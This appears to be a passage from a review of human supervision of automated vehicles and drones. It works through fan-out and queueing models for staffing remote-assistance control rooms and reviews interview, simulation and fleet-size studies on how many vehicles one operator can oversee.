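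The experiment is good evidence that unnoticed problems can cause more delay than queues, but the percentages are much less certain. Each level had only three participants, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred the loss of awareness from inactivity, counting time as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task. This may have included time when an operator had seen the problem and was still thinking about it, and they did not use a freeze-probe test to check what operators believed.

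The task also involved monitoring, even at the superactive level, because participants had to notice when a route needed changing. A remote assistance agent who hears an alert for each request should take less time to notice that a vehicle needs help.

### What catching up does to the estimate

Interaction time includes the time an operator needs to understand the vehicle's situation. Suppose the 60-second interaction in the example includes the 29 seconds that operators needed in the off-road trials when a vehicle reported a failed plan. That leaves 31 seconds for choosing and sending an instruction. When the vehicle could not report a cause, operators needed 162 seconds instead of 29. This would lengthen the interaction to 193 seconds and reduce fan-out from 11 to about four, before counting any waiting time. A car that can report why it has stopped might therefore help the operator more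 than one that runs a few minutes longer between stops.

Scholtz estimated that one operator could handle two vehicles in both wooded and arid terrain. In the basic formula, a fan-out of two means that a vehicle runs alone for only as long as an intervention lasts. An operator controlling a single vehicle could also do another task, but only some tasks would be suitable, and the operator would need a way to stay aware of the vehicle.

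### Remote assistance as a queue

When agents only answer requests, cars do not need to be assigned to particular agents. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) distinguish assignment-based from queue-based allocation in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a report from the research organisation MITRE. With a queue, any free agent can take the next request.

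If each car in a fleet of 100 needs help once every 30 minutes on average, the control room receives 3.33 requests a minute. If each request takes one minute to handle, that creates 3.33 minutes of work every minute. Five agents, one for every 20 cars, can do five minutes of work in that time, so they are busy 67% of the time.

The agents have spare time, but requests sometimes arrive close together and have to wait. The Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang published in 1917 and call centres still use, gives the probability of this. It applies when requests arrive independently at random, and when the time to handle one also varies at random around its average. For *m* agents and a workload of *a* (here 3.33), let

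S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

B = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a).

The probability that a request has to wait is B / (S + B). With five agents, S is 21.2 and B is 10.3, so about a third of requests wait. The average wait over all requests is this probability divided by the agents' spare capacity of 5 − 3.33 = 1.67 requests a minute, which gives 12 seconds.

| Agents for 100 cars | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
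|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 59 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 7 | 48% | 6% | 1 second |

Removing one agent from a team of five makes the average wait about five times as long, because the spare capacity that absorbs clusters of requests shrinks from 1.67 to 0.67 requests a minute. Waits also rise steeply in larger teams, but at a higher level of use. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) applies the Erlang C formula to teams of 6, 10 and 15 doctors who answer patients online. At the same level of use, patients of the larger teams are less likely to wait, but the probability of waiting still climbs sharply as the doctors approach full capacity.

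If requests triple to ten a minute, the five agents can answer only half of them, and the backlog grows by five a minute. The growth then slows, since a car already waiting does not send another request. The backlog levels off only when about half the fleet is out of action.

Sharing requests among all the agents greatly shortens the wait in normal conditions. If each of the five agents had 20 cars of their own, they would still be busy 67% of the time, but the average wait would be two minutes instead of 12 seconds, because some agents would be idle while cars waited for a colleague.

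The comparison assumes that a request takes one minute under either arrangement. But an agent who always supervises the same 20 cars may already know something about the one that needs help, while an agent who takes the next request from a queue often knows nothing about the car. If catching up adds 30 seconds to each request, the workload rises from 3.33 to 5, and five agents can no longer keep up. A sixth would be needed, and cars would then wait 53 seconds on average.

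In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) applied the Erlang C formula to all driving in the United States. He estimated that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road at the busiest hour of a Friday. He had no data on how often vehicles would request help, so he used the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018, once every 397 hours. He reasoned that a car should be no more likely to need help when no operator is free than a human driver is to fall ill at the wheel, a risk he estimated from medical events among airline pilots. By that standard, only about one request in 11,000 should have to wait.

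If each request takes five minutes, the country would need 19,072 remote operators, including those who are off shift. One-minute requests would reduce the number to 4,074, and ten-minute requests would raise it to 37,538. The delay target matters far less in a pool this large. When Goodall made it ten million times stricter, the number of operators rose by only 6.3%. A company estimating its staffing needs should therefore first find out how often its cars request help and how long each request takes. A disengagement rate from test cars in 2018 doesn't measure either of these for a present-day fleet.

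### What average times leave out

The basic fan-out formula uses average times and leaves no slack. Suppose the 11 cars run for 600 seconds on average and need 60 seconds of help on average, but the individual times vary at random. A standard queueing model for one operator with a fixed number of cars gives these results:

| Cars per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
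| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 129 seconds |

With 11 cars, each one waits more than two minutes every time it needs help, even if the operator notices every problem immediately. Only about eight are driving at any moment, instead of the ten that the formula implies. The table also shows that wait time depends on the number of vehicles. This limits the corrected formula, because a wait measured with four drones cannot be used without adjustment in a calculation for ten.

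Averaging across dissimilar vehicles causes a separate error. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their work on human-robot teams covers only identical robots with independent tasks, and the original fan-out formula has the same restriction. Suppose half of a fleet drives on quiet roads with a neglect time of 1,000 seconds, and the other half drives in a crowded centre with a neglect time of 200 seconds. The average is still 600 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 11. But a car in the centre takes up 23% of an operator's time and a car on the quiet roads takes up less than 6%, so an operator with equal numbers of both could cover only seven cars.

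Interaction time may also grow with the number of vehicles, as Olsen and Goodrich expected from the start. They divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to compare. Understanding also takes longer, because the operator has more to remember and more varied situations to switch between. They thought this was probably the greatest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

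If the interaction takes 60 seconds with one car and just three seconds more for each additional car, fan-out is about eight instead of 11. The three-second figure is hypothetical, and only experiments that vary the number of vehicles can measure the real one. A display that automatically selects the next vehicle would save the time spent choosing, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that operators might take longer to understand the situation because they wouldn't know why the system had selected that vehicle.

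### Requests that arrive together, or never arrive

In the queue example, one car's request does not make another's more likely. Real requests often have a common cause. A closed road can stop every car that reaches it, and a power cut can affect cars across a district.

Goodall tested his model with a sudden evacuation that put a million extra vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests would have to wait, but the average wait would be only eight seconds. This result assumes that each car would still ask for help once every 397 hours, the same rate as in normal conditions. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at the same time. Even if all 19,072 of Goodall's operators were working, and each vehicle took five minutes, the last vehicles would wait more than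 half an hour.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses data on New York taxis and GM Cruise's disengagement reports to estimate how many operators a driverless taxi service would need if requests arrived in groups. In the most extreme case, with a batch size of 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need no more operators than taxis. That still compares well with a driver in every car, but it falls far short of 20 cars per operator.

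A queueing model also counts only the requests that vehicles send. Goodall explicitly assumes that a vehicle can predict when it will need help and give reasonable warning. He notes that the California figures include cases where the test driver stepped in first, and that the cars probably failed to detect other situations where they needed a human. A car that has mistaken a lorry for a queue of traffic sends no request, so the model records no workload or delay for it, however long it stands there.

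In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman describes the resulting trade-off. A car that requests help too often takes up staff and may delay trips, while a car that fails to request it may do something dangerous. He argues that counting requests harms safety if it pressures developers to reduce them. In the example with 100 cars, halving the number of requests would cut the agents' busy time from 67% to 33%, whether the cars had become more capable or merely requested help less often when they needed it.

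*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) counts a car as needing a supervisor whenever it is about to join a motorway at the same point as another vehicle, whether or not it requests help. To cover every such event, a company would need as many supervisors as there are simultaneous events at the busiest moment of the day. If the company accepts a small chance that some events go unsupervised, a queueing model gives a lower number. The method suits hazards that a computer can predict from traffic data, so it would not cover a car misreading a lorry.

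### The 70% guideline

Utilisation is the share of working time an operator spends on tasks. Cummings and Mitchell report that, in several studies, operators performed significantly worse once utilisation exceeded 70%. These include earlier work by Cummings and Guerlain on operators' capacity to supervise autonomous vehicles. The 70% threshold therefore comes from observations of how people performed rather than from a queueing formula.

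The queueing results give a separate reason to leave slack. In the example with one operator and random timing, utilisation is 66% with eight cars and 73% with nine, so the guideline would allow eight. This is three fewer than the basic formula gives, before any allowance for unnoticed problems.

A very large pool of operators can answer requests promptly even when each person has hardly a pause between them. Goodall's inputs imply that his operators would be busy for about 95% of the peak hour, yet almost no request would wait, because random clusters of requests even out across thousands of operators. Staffing based on delay alone would therefore allow this workload. Keeping utilisation at 70% in the peak hour would require about 25,800 operators instead of 19,072.

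The guideline is best used as a warning that a plan leaves too little slack. An operator below 70% may still not be coping. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. An operator with little to do can also lose awareness through boredom. It is also unclear what counts as busy time during monitoring. Cummings and Mitchell's definition of a task includes perception, so an operator who watches the screens attentively all day might be 100% busy without touching a control.

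### Staffing models for robotaxis

Recent models of robotaxi staffing describe different jobs. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, study a ride-hailing service in which people drive the cars remotely and there are fewer drivers than cars. The University of Minnesota's *Could remote drivers be the future of ride-hailing?* explains that a driver and a car are paired only for one customer's trip. In the model, the effect of employing fewer drivers depends on whether the service has too few cars for its workload, an intermediate number or plenty. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, examined a similar trade-off for remotely driven lorries.

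A remote driver is occupied for a whole trip, while an agent who gives advice may spend a minute on a car and then move on. One person can therefore assist many more cars than they could drive, so the ratios from these models of remote driving do not apply to remote assistance.

Staffing is also harder when one job combines monitoring and assistance. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that one person cannot oversee a whole fleet while supporting one vehicle, because building situation awareness demands too much attention. The framework separates a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles, from a remote operator, who deals with one at a time. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes a remote operator. Unless a colleague then watches the other vehicles, new problems with them can go unnoticed until the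 manager finishes assisting.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through road works, found that operators could handle several requests at once, within limits. It suggests that these limits depend on how long vehicles can be left alone and how many missed requests are acceptable. The operators were alert and rested, so the limits may not apply at the end of a shift.

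No formula can determine how long a car may wait, so the company or its regulator has to decide. Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to set a ratio. Planners can work bottom up, by adding up the workload of each task, or top down, by starting with the results the whole system has to achieve. For the fleet of 100 cars, the bottom-up method with the 70% guideline gives five agents. If the company instead requires an average wait of no more than five seconds, it needs six agents.

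## Interviews and exploratory simulations with remote operators

Staffing models include the time an operator takes to understand a vehicle, but they don't show what the operator looks at during that time. Researchers have studied this by interviewing people and watching them use prototype control rooms, though few of the participants had worked as remote operators. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, a study of control-centre design, relied on earlier publications and a workshop with developers because there were no control centres for highly automated vehicles whose staff the researchers could consult. In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues interviewed 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham and compiled 105 scenarios. Such experts know where vehicles get into difficulty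 on their site, but they may not know what an operator would need to see on a screen to help.

### Ten simulated trucks at Scania

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) had 15 people look after ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. All the participants worked at the truck maker Scania, which took part in the project. Eight developed automated driving functions, three worked on remote operation, and one managed a fleet of ordinary trucks. Only one was a control-room operator, at a test facility. After a 15-minute introduction, each person worked for about an hour and a half while thinking aloud.

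The participants had three tasks. In what the researchers call assessment, which is mostly remote monitoring, they followed the trucks on a list, a map and a diagram of the time gaps between them. They could also hold trucks back at the hubs to keep the traffic even. In remote assistance, they gave a truck permission or an instruction. For remote driving, they moved to a second desk with a steering wheel and pedals. Five events interrupted the monitoring:

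| Event | What the screen showed | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Road works | A delay in the vehicle list, but no alert | Nothing |
| Bathtub on the road | A request to cross the side line | Approve the request |
| Failing sensor | An alert, with the truck slowing to 30 km/h | Start a safe stop |
| Water on the road | A request for a driver | Drive through the puddle |
| Loading dock | A request for a driver | Drive to the right bay |

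The participants had the most trouble seeing their surroundings when they were driving. The driving desk had a narrow view, and the extra camera images were on the other desk. Several found the loading dock stressful because they could not see enough to find the bay and avoid obstacles. While monitoring, they had more difficulty with prediction. They wanted to know how delaying one truck would affect the others and whether it would cause any missed deliveries. Most preferred the diagram of time gaps to the map because two trucks that look close on a map can be far apart in time if they are moving slowly through a hub.

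Several participants missed alerts, even though each alert came with a sound and appeared in three places. The most prominent notice, at the top of the screen, disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting people from other work. Participants asked for a ranking to help them decide when to drop one task for another. Andersson and colleagues add that the ranking should depend on where a truck is as well as what is wrong with it, because a truck that breaks down at a hub entrance soon holds up others. The road works raised no alert, and participants found them harder to diagnose than events in which the system suggested a solution. They also rated the workload slightly higher for the road works and the loading dock, but the differences between events were not statistically significant.

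Some participants got bored within the hour and a half. Andersson and colleagues accept that operators will be out of the loop for part of a shift, and want designers to focus on helping them regain an understanding of the whole fleet or a single truck, as needed. The researchers had expected participants to find it hard to switch between monitoring, assisting and driving, but participants thought it was a natural part of the work. This is weak evidence against research that links task switching to errors and delays, because it rests on comments, ratings and observation, and people may not notice that they have become slower.

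One participant wanted more information before driving on but felt they had to trust the system. Others found the work easy because they accepted what the system suggested, which the researchers saw as possible over-reliance. Approving the request was the right answer in the bathtub event, so the result would not show whether a participant had checked the route. Participants also asked who would be liable if they hit something the screen had not shown.

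Most of these 15 people understood automated trucks far better than a newly hired operator would. If even they missed alerts, a sound and a red border are probably not enough, but the group was too small and unrepresentative to show how often working operators would miss them. Several participants thought they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else was happening. The study tested only that number, and participants worried about problems with several trucks at once.

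### Information for driving one car

Graf's (2024) Munich dissertation, *Far Out*, describes two studies of what people would want to know before and while driving an automated car remotely. In the first, 18 IT professionals from the car industry imagined that such a car needed their help and, with the screen still off, said what they expected to see. They then drove the car in a simulator, using a 180-degree picture from three cameras, and discussed the experience afterwards. From their answers, Graf drew up 80 requirements in 12 groups, including the car's position, faults, projected stopping point, sensors and network connection, as well as the weather.

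In the second study, ten people considered a car blocked by an obstacle at a busy junction. They chose the information they would need to drive it safely and rated each item from 1 to 5. This reduced the list to 20 items. Eight people gave the top rating to an all-round view, and eight to information about obstacles. Seven gave it to the status of the sensors, although seven also put this item on a secondary display. Six gave it to "vehicle issues", which covers past, present and expected problems. Only one gave it to the position of the fleet's other vehicles.

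None of the participants in either study had remotely controlled an automated car, so the ratings show what people expect to need rather than what they use. Both studies also concerned remote driving of a single car. Someone who monitors 20 cars would probably care much more about where the others are and have little use for the steering-wheel angle, another of the 80 requirements. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) addresses information requirements for both remote driving and remote assistance.

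Research on drones and rescue robots suggests how the list changes with the job. Graf describes a framework by Drury and Scott in which drone operators need less information as the drones become more automated. When several people control several drones, however, each person also needs to know what colleagues are doing and intend to do. Riley and Endsley observed robot-assisted rescue training in which operators struggled to work out where their robot was, interpret the information it sent and share their understanding with their team.

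Tener and Lanir (2022), in *Driving from a Distance*, came closer to current practice with road vehicles. They observed several teleoperation sessions and interviewed 14 experts, and they attribute most of the difficulties to the operator's physical separation from the vehicle. Haifa HCI's *Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation interfaces*, a project page from their research group, adds that operators have to gain awareness quickly, under a heavy mental load and with impaired visibility. DriveU.auto's *Teleoperation Interfaces*, which summarizes the interviews, puts the lack of physical sensing first among the challenges. The company sells video links for teleoperation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its summary also reproduces counts of how often the experts mentioned each kind of challenge, but these don't measure how often each problem delays a vehicle or causes an error.

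Experienced remote drivers seem to adjust to the work, although they still struggle with network delays and unreliable connections, and their training is not standardised. Their experience is most relevant to other remote drivers.

### Bus controllers and engineers at the DLR workplaces

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a control desk for driverless shuttle buses. *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) reports the reactions of 12 men with at least four years' experience in German public transport control centres. Because of the pandemic, they tried the desk online as a clickable mock-up of seven screens, with still images in place of video. They dealt with a shuttle that could not steer fully, one that had stopped for a possible obstacle, and one whose door would not close because of a suitcase.

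The controllers rated the features' usefulness at 4.57 out of 5 on average, but some asked for changes. Four wanted a display of how many passengers were on board. Three wanted the system to rank disturbances, and one of them said that passengers' emergency calls should come first. Three wanted new notifications to stand out visually, and two wanted them to make a sound. Three wanted to move or zoom the cameras, and two wanted the shuttle's exact position with street names and house numbers.

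The controllers rated their own situation awareness at about the midpoint of the scale in all three scenarios. Kettwich and colleagues suspect that the unfinished mock-up lowered the ratings. They also argue that the controllers must have understood the situation, because in two scenarios the controllers rated themselves well on anticipating what would happen next. That argument holds only if people go through the levels of situation awareness in order, and it relies on self-ratings, which may only reflect confidence. Kettwich and colleagues also suggest giving each operator more shuttles, because the controllers reported a low workload. But the controllers dealt with one disturbance at a time, so their ratings are little help in deciding how many shuttles one operator should supervise.

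In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) turned the mock-up into a working prototype and tested it on 34 people aged 23 to 31 with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of remote supervisors. The scenarios came from *A Helping Human Hand* (2022), a DLR catalogue based on interviews, observation and video analysis with control-centre staff. In one, the vehicle mistook the reflection of buildings in a puddle for an obstacle. In another, a road was closed and participants had to choose a new route. In the third, which was close to the lorry case, a parked vehicle blocked the lane and participants marked out a path round it through the oncoming lane.

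Participants dealt with each scenario three times. In two of those runs, they also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table shows averages over the three scenarios.

| Extra task | Time to resolve the request | Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 seconds | 7.6 | 6.5 |
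| Previous digit | 41 seconds | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| The digit before that | 47 seconds | 6.0 | 10.3 |

The extra task did not make people slower to accept a request, which took six to eight seconds on average. People took about seven seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version of the task than with the easier one. Neither version differed reliably from no extra task, but everyone did the trials without digits first, so practice may have hidden some of the effect.

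Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants gained sufficient awareness even under the extra load. They measured awareness only with SART, whose score falls when people report higher demands on their attention. The drop from 7.6 to 6.0 may therefore reflect the effort of remembering digits more than a poorer understanding of the street. SART also has no threshold for sufficient awareness.

Participants took 51 seconds to resolve the parked-vehicle scenario without the extra task, close to the 60 seconds assumed in the fan-out example. They had rehearsed all three scenarios, so an agent connecting to an unfamiliar street would probably take longer.

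### Which needs recur, and where the studies disagree

Some needs come up in several of these studies, including Bogg and Birrell's simulation, while others have support from only one kind of participant. Researchers have since tested displays that address several of these needs.

| What the operator needs to know | Where the need appears |
|---|---|
| Why the vehicle has stopped or slowed | Andersson and colleagues' participants had trouble diagnosing a delay that came without an explanation. Graf's rated vehicle issues highly. |
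| How long it has been standing | Bogg and Birrell's participants became suspicious of long stops. The Scania and DLR displays showed delays or departure times. |
| What it has detected | Graf's participants gave high ratings to obstacles and sensor status. The puddle in Schrank and colleagues' test shows why the camera picture is needed as well. |
| Where it intends to go | Kettwich and colleagues' controllers valued the planned path, and two wanted it to be clearer. |
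| What is happening inside | Kettwich and colleagues' controllers asked about passenger numbers. Bogg and Birrell's participants could not tell whether boarding had finished. |
| Which vehicle to help first | Participants asked for ranked alerts in both the Scania study and Kettwich and colleagues' study. |
| What an intervention would do to the other vehicles | Andersson and colleagues' participants asked for such predictions. |

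The length of a stop has the least direct support. It is not among the 20 items that Graf's participants chose. A late departure is not the same as a long stop, since a shuttle can be late without standing still. Bogg and Birrell's results are still a good reason to test a timer. Graf's 20 items also don't include passengers as a separate item, and the simulation with freight trucks didn't involve any. The people who asked about passengers were public-transport controllers, who deal with them every day.

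Scania's participants hardly used their map, while the DLR controllers rated theirs highly and wanted more detail on it. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A map doesn't help much with keeping even time gaps between trucks, but a controller sending a technician to a broken-down shuttle needs to know which street it is on.

Opinions on cameras and screens are harder to reconcile. Nine of Graf's ten participants wanted an all-round view on the main display, but Kettwich and colleagues doubted that this would improve awareness much and preferred cameras that operators could adjust. Four of the DLR controllers liked information spread across several monitors, but others wanted no more than five screens, or just one for the video. Asking more people is unlikely to settle this, because people may like an arrangement that doesn't help them understand the vehicle.

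Participants and researchers also disagree about who should talk to passengers and roadside services. Scania's participants expected to contact roadside assistance themselves, and two of the DLR controllers particularly liked the direct link to other people. Schrank and colleagues would give passenger communication to someone else, because extra tasks use up attention. Their evidence comes from a digit task unrelated to the vehicle. Calling the passengers also takes attention, but it may be the quickest way to get a suitcase moved out of the door.

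## Experiments on the number of vehicles per operator

Scania's participants all supervised the same number of trucks. To learn how an extra vehicle affects an operator, researchers have to vary the fleet size and keep the rest of the task the same. This is difficult because a larger fleet normally has more problems per hour and often requires smaller pictures on the screen.

### Three to nine cars in Coventry

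Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports the main results of the closest test for road vehicles, the simulation in which people called for help during ordinary passenger stops. Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell attribute much of this spread to experiments that combined watching vehicles with solving their problems, since some problems take far longer to solve than others. They therefore had participants leave all the problem-solving to an imaginary colleague.

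In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), 24 participants each completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. They were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring before. Each car was shown as a video of a simulated drive around Coventry, and all the videos shared one 50-inch screen. A timer showed how long a car had been stopped, a message gave the reason, and a coloured border indicated how likely the car was to need help.

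The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Some stops lasted longer, 51 seconds on average, and gave participants a reason to call for help. Each car made about one of these longer stops every ten minutes, so there were four or five per trial for a participant with three cars and 13 or 14 for one with nine.

Awareness was highest with five cars, and participants monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often mistook ordinary stops for ones that needed a human. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, about as long as people in other simulators needed to feel safe enough to take control.

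The result for nine cars is less clear. Bogg and Birrell conclude that people could temporarily manage up to nine "without significant performance degradation", while Coventry University announced that performance "dropped considerably" with nine. The experiment had several measures of performance, including speed and accuracy, and it is unclear which ones these statements refer to. They could both be true, because averages can differ considerably without the difference being statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample of 24 people that left a one in five chance of missing a real small to medium effect. The journal article is the better authority on what the statistical tests found, but the lack of a significant difference is a poor reason to give someone nine cars for a whole shift.

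The experiment also doesn't support the word "temporarily", because the number of cars stayed the same throughout each trial. No participant went from five cars to nine when a colleague left the room. An operator who did would also have to catch up on four unfamiliar cars.

Awareness in this experiment was best with five cars. That differs from the opening claim in the university's announcement, that one person can safely monitor up to five. The videos played the same way whatever the participant did, so missing a car had no consequences.

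As the number of cars grew, each picture got smaller, because the screen was divided equally among them, and participants had more stops to judge. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a larger fleet with this particular screen, which is what people running a control room would want to know, but not how much of that effect comes from the number of cars alone.

The cars' messages also helped participants decide when to intervene. In a later analysis, Bogg and Birrell found that participants called for help 92% of the time when a car's message asked for it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when the message did not. Participants also intervened more often when an expected colour change failed to appear. The result of five to seven cars therefore applies to cars that can usually detect whether they need help. A car that had mistaken a parked lorry for a queue might display "Stopped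 In Congestion", and most participants would probably believe it.

### Five to fifteen inspection drones

Unlike the Coventry participants, those in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) had to solve problems. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, supervised simulated fleets of five, ten and 15 drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. They wore a headset that showed the district as a three-dimensional model on a table, with miniature drones moving around it.

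The drones inspected the buildings on their own, but pilots had to relaunch them after charging and could send them to a different surface. If a drone lost satellite positioning, the pilot might fly it by hand to a more open space while the others continued automatically. Each mission lasted seven minutes. The researchers paused it three times to ask freeze-probe questions about the drones and the inspection's progress.

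| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Workload rose with fleet size, but the small increase from ten drones to 15 could easily be chance, because there were six pilots and their ratings varied widely. The clearest change was a sharp fall in awareness of the drones' status between five drones and ten, with little change after that. The pilots' ratings of their own awareness kept falling from ten drones to 15, although their test scores were almost the same.

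Xu and colleagues regard five to ten drones as the practical range. Ten seems high if the operator has to know which drones are in trouble, because operators knew this about as poorly with ten as with 15. But 15 was not too many if the aim is to inspect as many points as possible, since multiplying the points inspected per drone by the fleet size gives about 198 points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15.

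The site had only 532 points. If each point counts once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 each. Nearly half of the fall in the average from 38.2 to 32.1 was therefore unavoidable and cannot be attributed to an overloaded pilot.

The difficulty of the questions also changed with the size of the fleet. Two questions were about how many drones had stopped their automatic work and why each had stopped. Position failures increased in proportion to the number of drones, so pilots with 15 had more to remember. But scores rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on a question about which buildings had drones working on them. There were only five buildings, so the answer was probably easier to guess with 15 drones in the air.

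Pilots also changed how they worked. One said that with fewer drones he could reroute them to finish the small buildings first, but with a large fleet he concentrated on keeping them all safe. Another repeatedly went through a mental checklist of spread, progress, warning sounds and batteries. A third laid out routes before take-off to avoid trouble later. With 15 drones, most of the work was answering alerts. One licensed pilot considered five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

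Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from the times they measured in the simulation. They call this an upper bound because delayed video, poor position data and greater risk would lengthen interventions in real flights and shorten the time that drones could fly alone. The freeze-probe scores are another reason for caution, because pilots supervising ten drones, which is within the calculated fan-out, had already lost track of much of what was happening to individual drones.

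### Where NASA's limit of four comes from

NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology studied people who supervise highly automated aircraft. According to Aerospace America, a consultant who attended a presentation of the study said the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". She called it the first practical indication of what the ratio of aircraft to operators should be.

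The paper, as quoted in the magazine, is more cautious. In the live tests, five drones flew at once but each supervisor watched only one. The researchers then simulated supervising several aircraft and asked operators for their opinions. When they enlarged still images of the display to show ten aircraft, operators worried that there was too much information to follow. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

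This is a judgement about one display, based partly on still images, and it doesn't show that anyone performed worse with a fifth aircraft. According to the paper, operators also said repeatedly that they could not watch several aircraft at once, and that automation should handle the routine parts of flight. Taken literally, that feedback would limit each operator to one aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

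Earlier tests of NASA's control-station software had the same restriction. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes software meant mainly for studying how one person can manage several vehicles. Six operators tried it with simulated aircraft and seven with real ones, but each managed only one aircraft. They rated the software's usability high and the quality of its information slightly lower. We can't tell from these ratings whether the display would still work with four aircraft.

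NASA has since designed an experiment that directly varies the number of aircraft per operator. In *NASA Study*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) planned to show 30 drone operators and pilots ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task sometimes replaces the recording, and participants have to say whether a shape is in the same position as the one three shapes earlier. The researchers vary the length and frequency of these interruptions, and use a freeze-probe test to find out what participants still know about the aircraft. This design can separate the effect of more aircraft from that of more frequent interruptions, which the Coventry and FleetScape experiments could not do.

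Chancey and Politowicz expected people to perceive and understand less with four aircraft than with two. They cite an earlier experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues in which students watched one, two or three videos. Interruptions lowered the students' comprehension of what was happening but had no significant effect on their perception. So an operator who returns from helping one aircraft may remember where the other three are without knowing what they are doing. Chancey and Politowicz had tested eight people when they presented the work in October 2024.

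In a simulation of flights in the San Francisco Bay Area, NASA and the air-taxi company Wisk put one supervisor in charge of three autonomous aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists communication response times, task delays, awareness and workload as the measurements. A simulation with three aircraft can show whether one supervisor can manage three under those conditions, but finding the maximum would require testing other fleet sizes.

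### Earlier limits of two to twelve

Chancey and Politowicz also list limits from older research, mostly on military vehicles:

| Vehicles per person | Research |
|---|---|
| 2 drones | Dixon and colleagues (2005) |
| 4 drones | Ruff and colleagues (2002, 2004); Dunlap (2006) |
| 5 drones | Cummings and colleagues (2007) |
| 8 drones | Lewis and colleagues (2006) |
| 4 to 8 robots | Humann and Pollard (2019) |
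| 12 missiles | Cummings and Guerlain (2007) |

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper gave people one, two or four drones, so their experiments can show how supervision gets harder between one drone and four, but they can't rule out one person supervising five. The missile results are a poor guide to supervising vehicles that have to return, because someone who redirects a missile in flight does not have to land it, recharge it or find out why it has stopped.

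Most of this research also assumed that the person who watches a vehicle will deal with its problems. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, explain that the first phase of NASA's work on integrating drones into ordinary airspace assumed an even simpler arrangement, with no more than one drone per pilot. Its requirements for collision-avoidance displays did not allow for more, so meeting them is not evidence that a display works for a pilot supervising several drones.

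### Delivery drones and a swarm of over 100

The number of vehicles per operator is much larger in studies where the operator doesn't have to follow each vehicle. Julie Adams of Oregon State University studied pilots using the control system of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. She presented the results to the m:N Working Group (2025), which brings together government, industry and academics to work on flights with few operators (*m*) and many aircraft (*N*).

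Each pilot was responsible for 10 to 24 nests, the sites from which the drones operate. In some trials, the pilot had to keep the drones clear of one or two other aircraft, and in others, the weather turned bad. Pilots interacted with the system more when they had more nests, but their workload and awareness did not change much. Workload stayed low to moderate throughout, and awareness improved slightly when more drones were flying.

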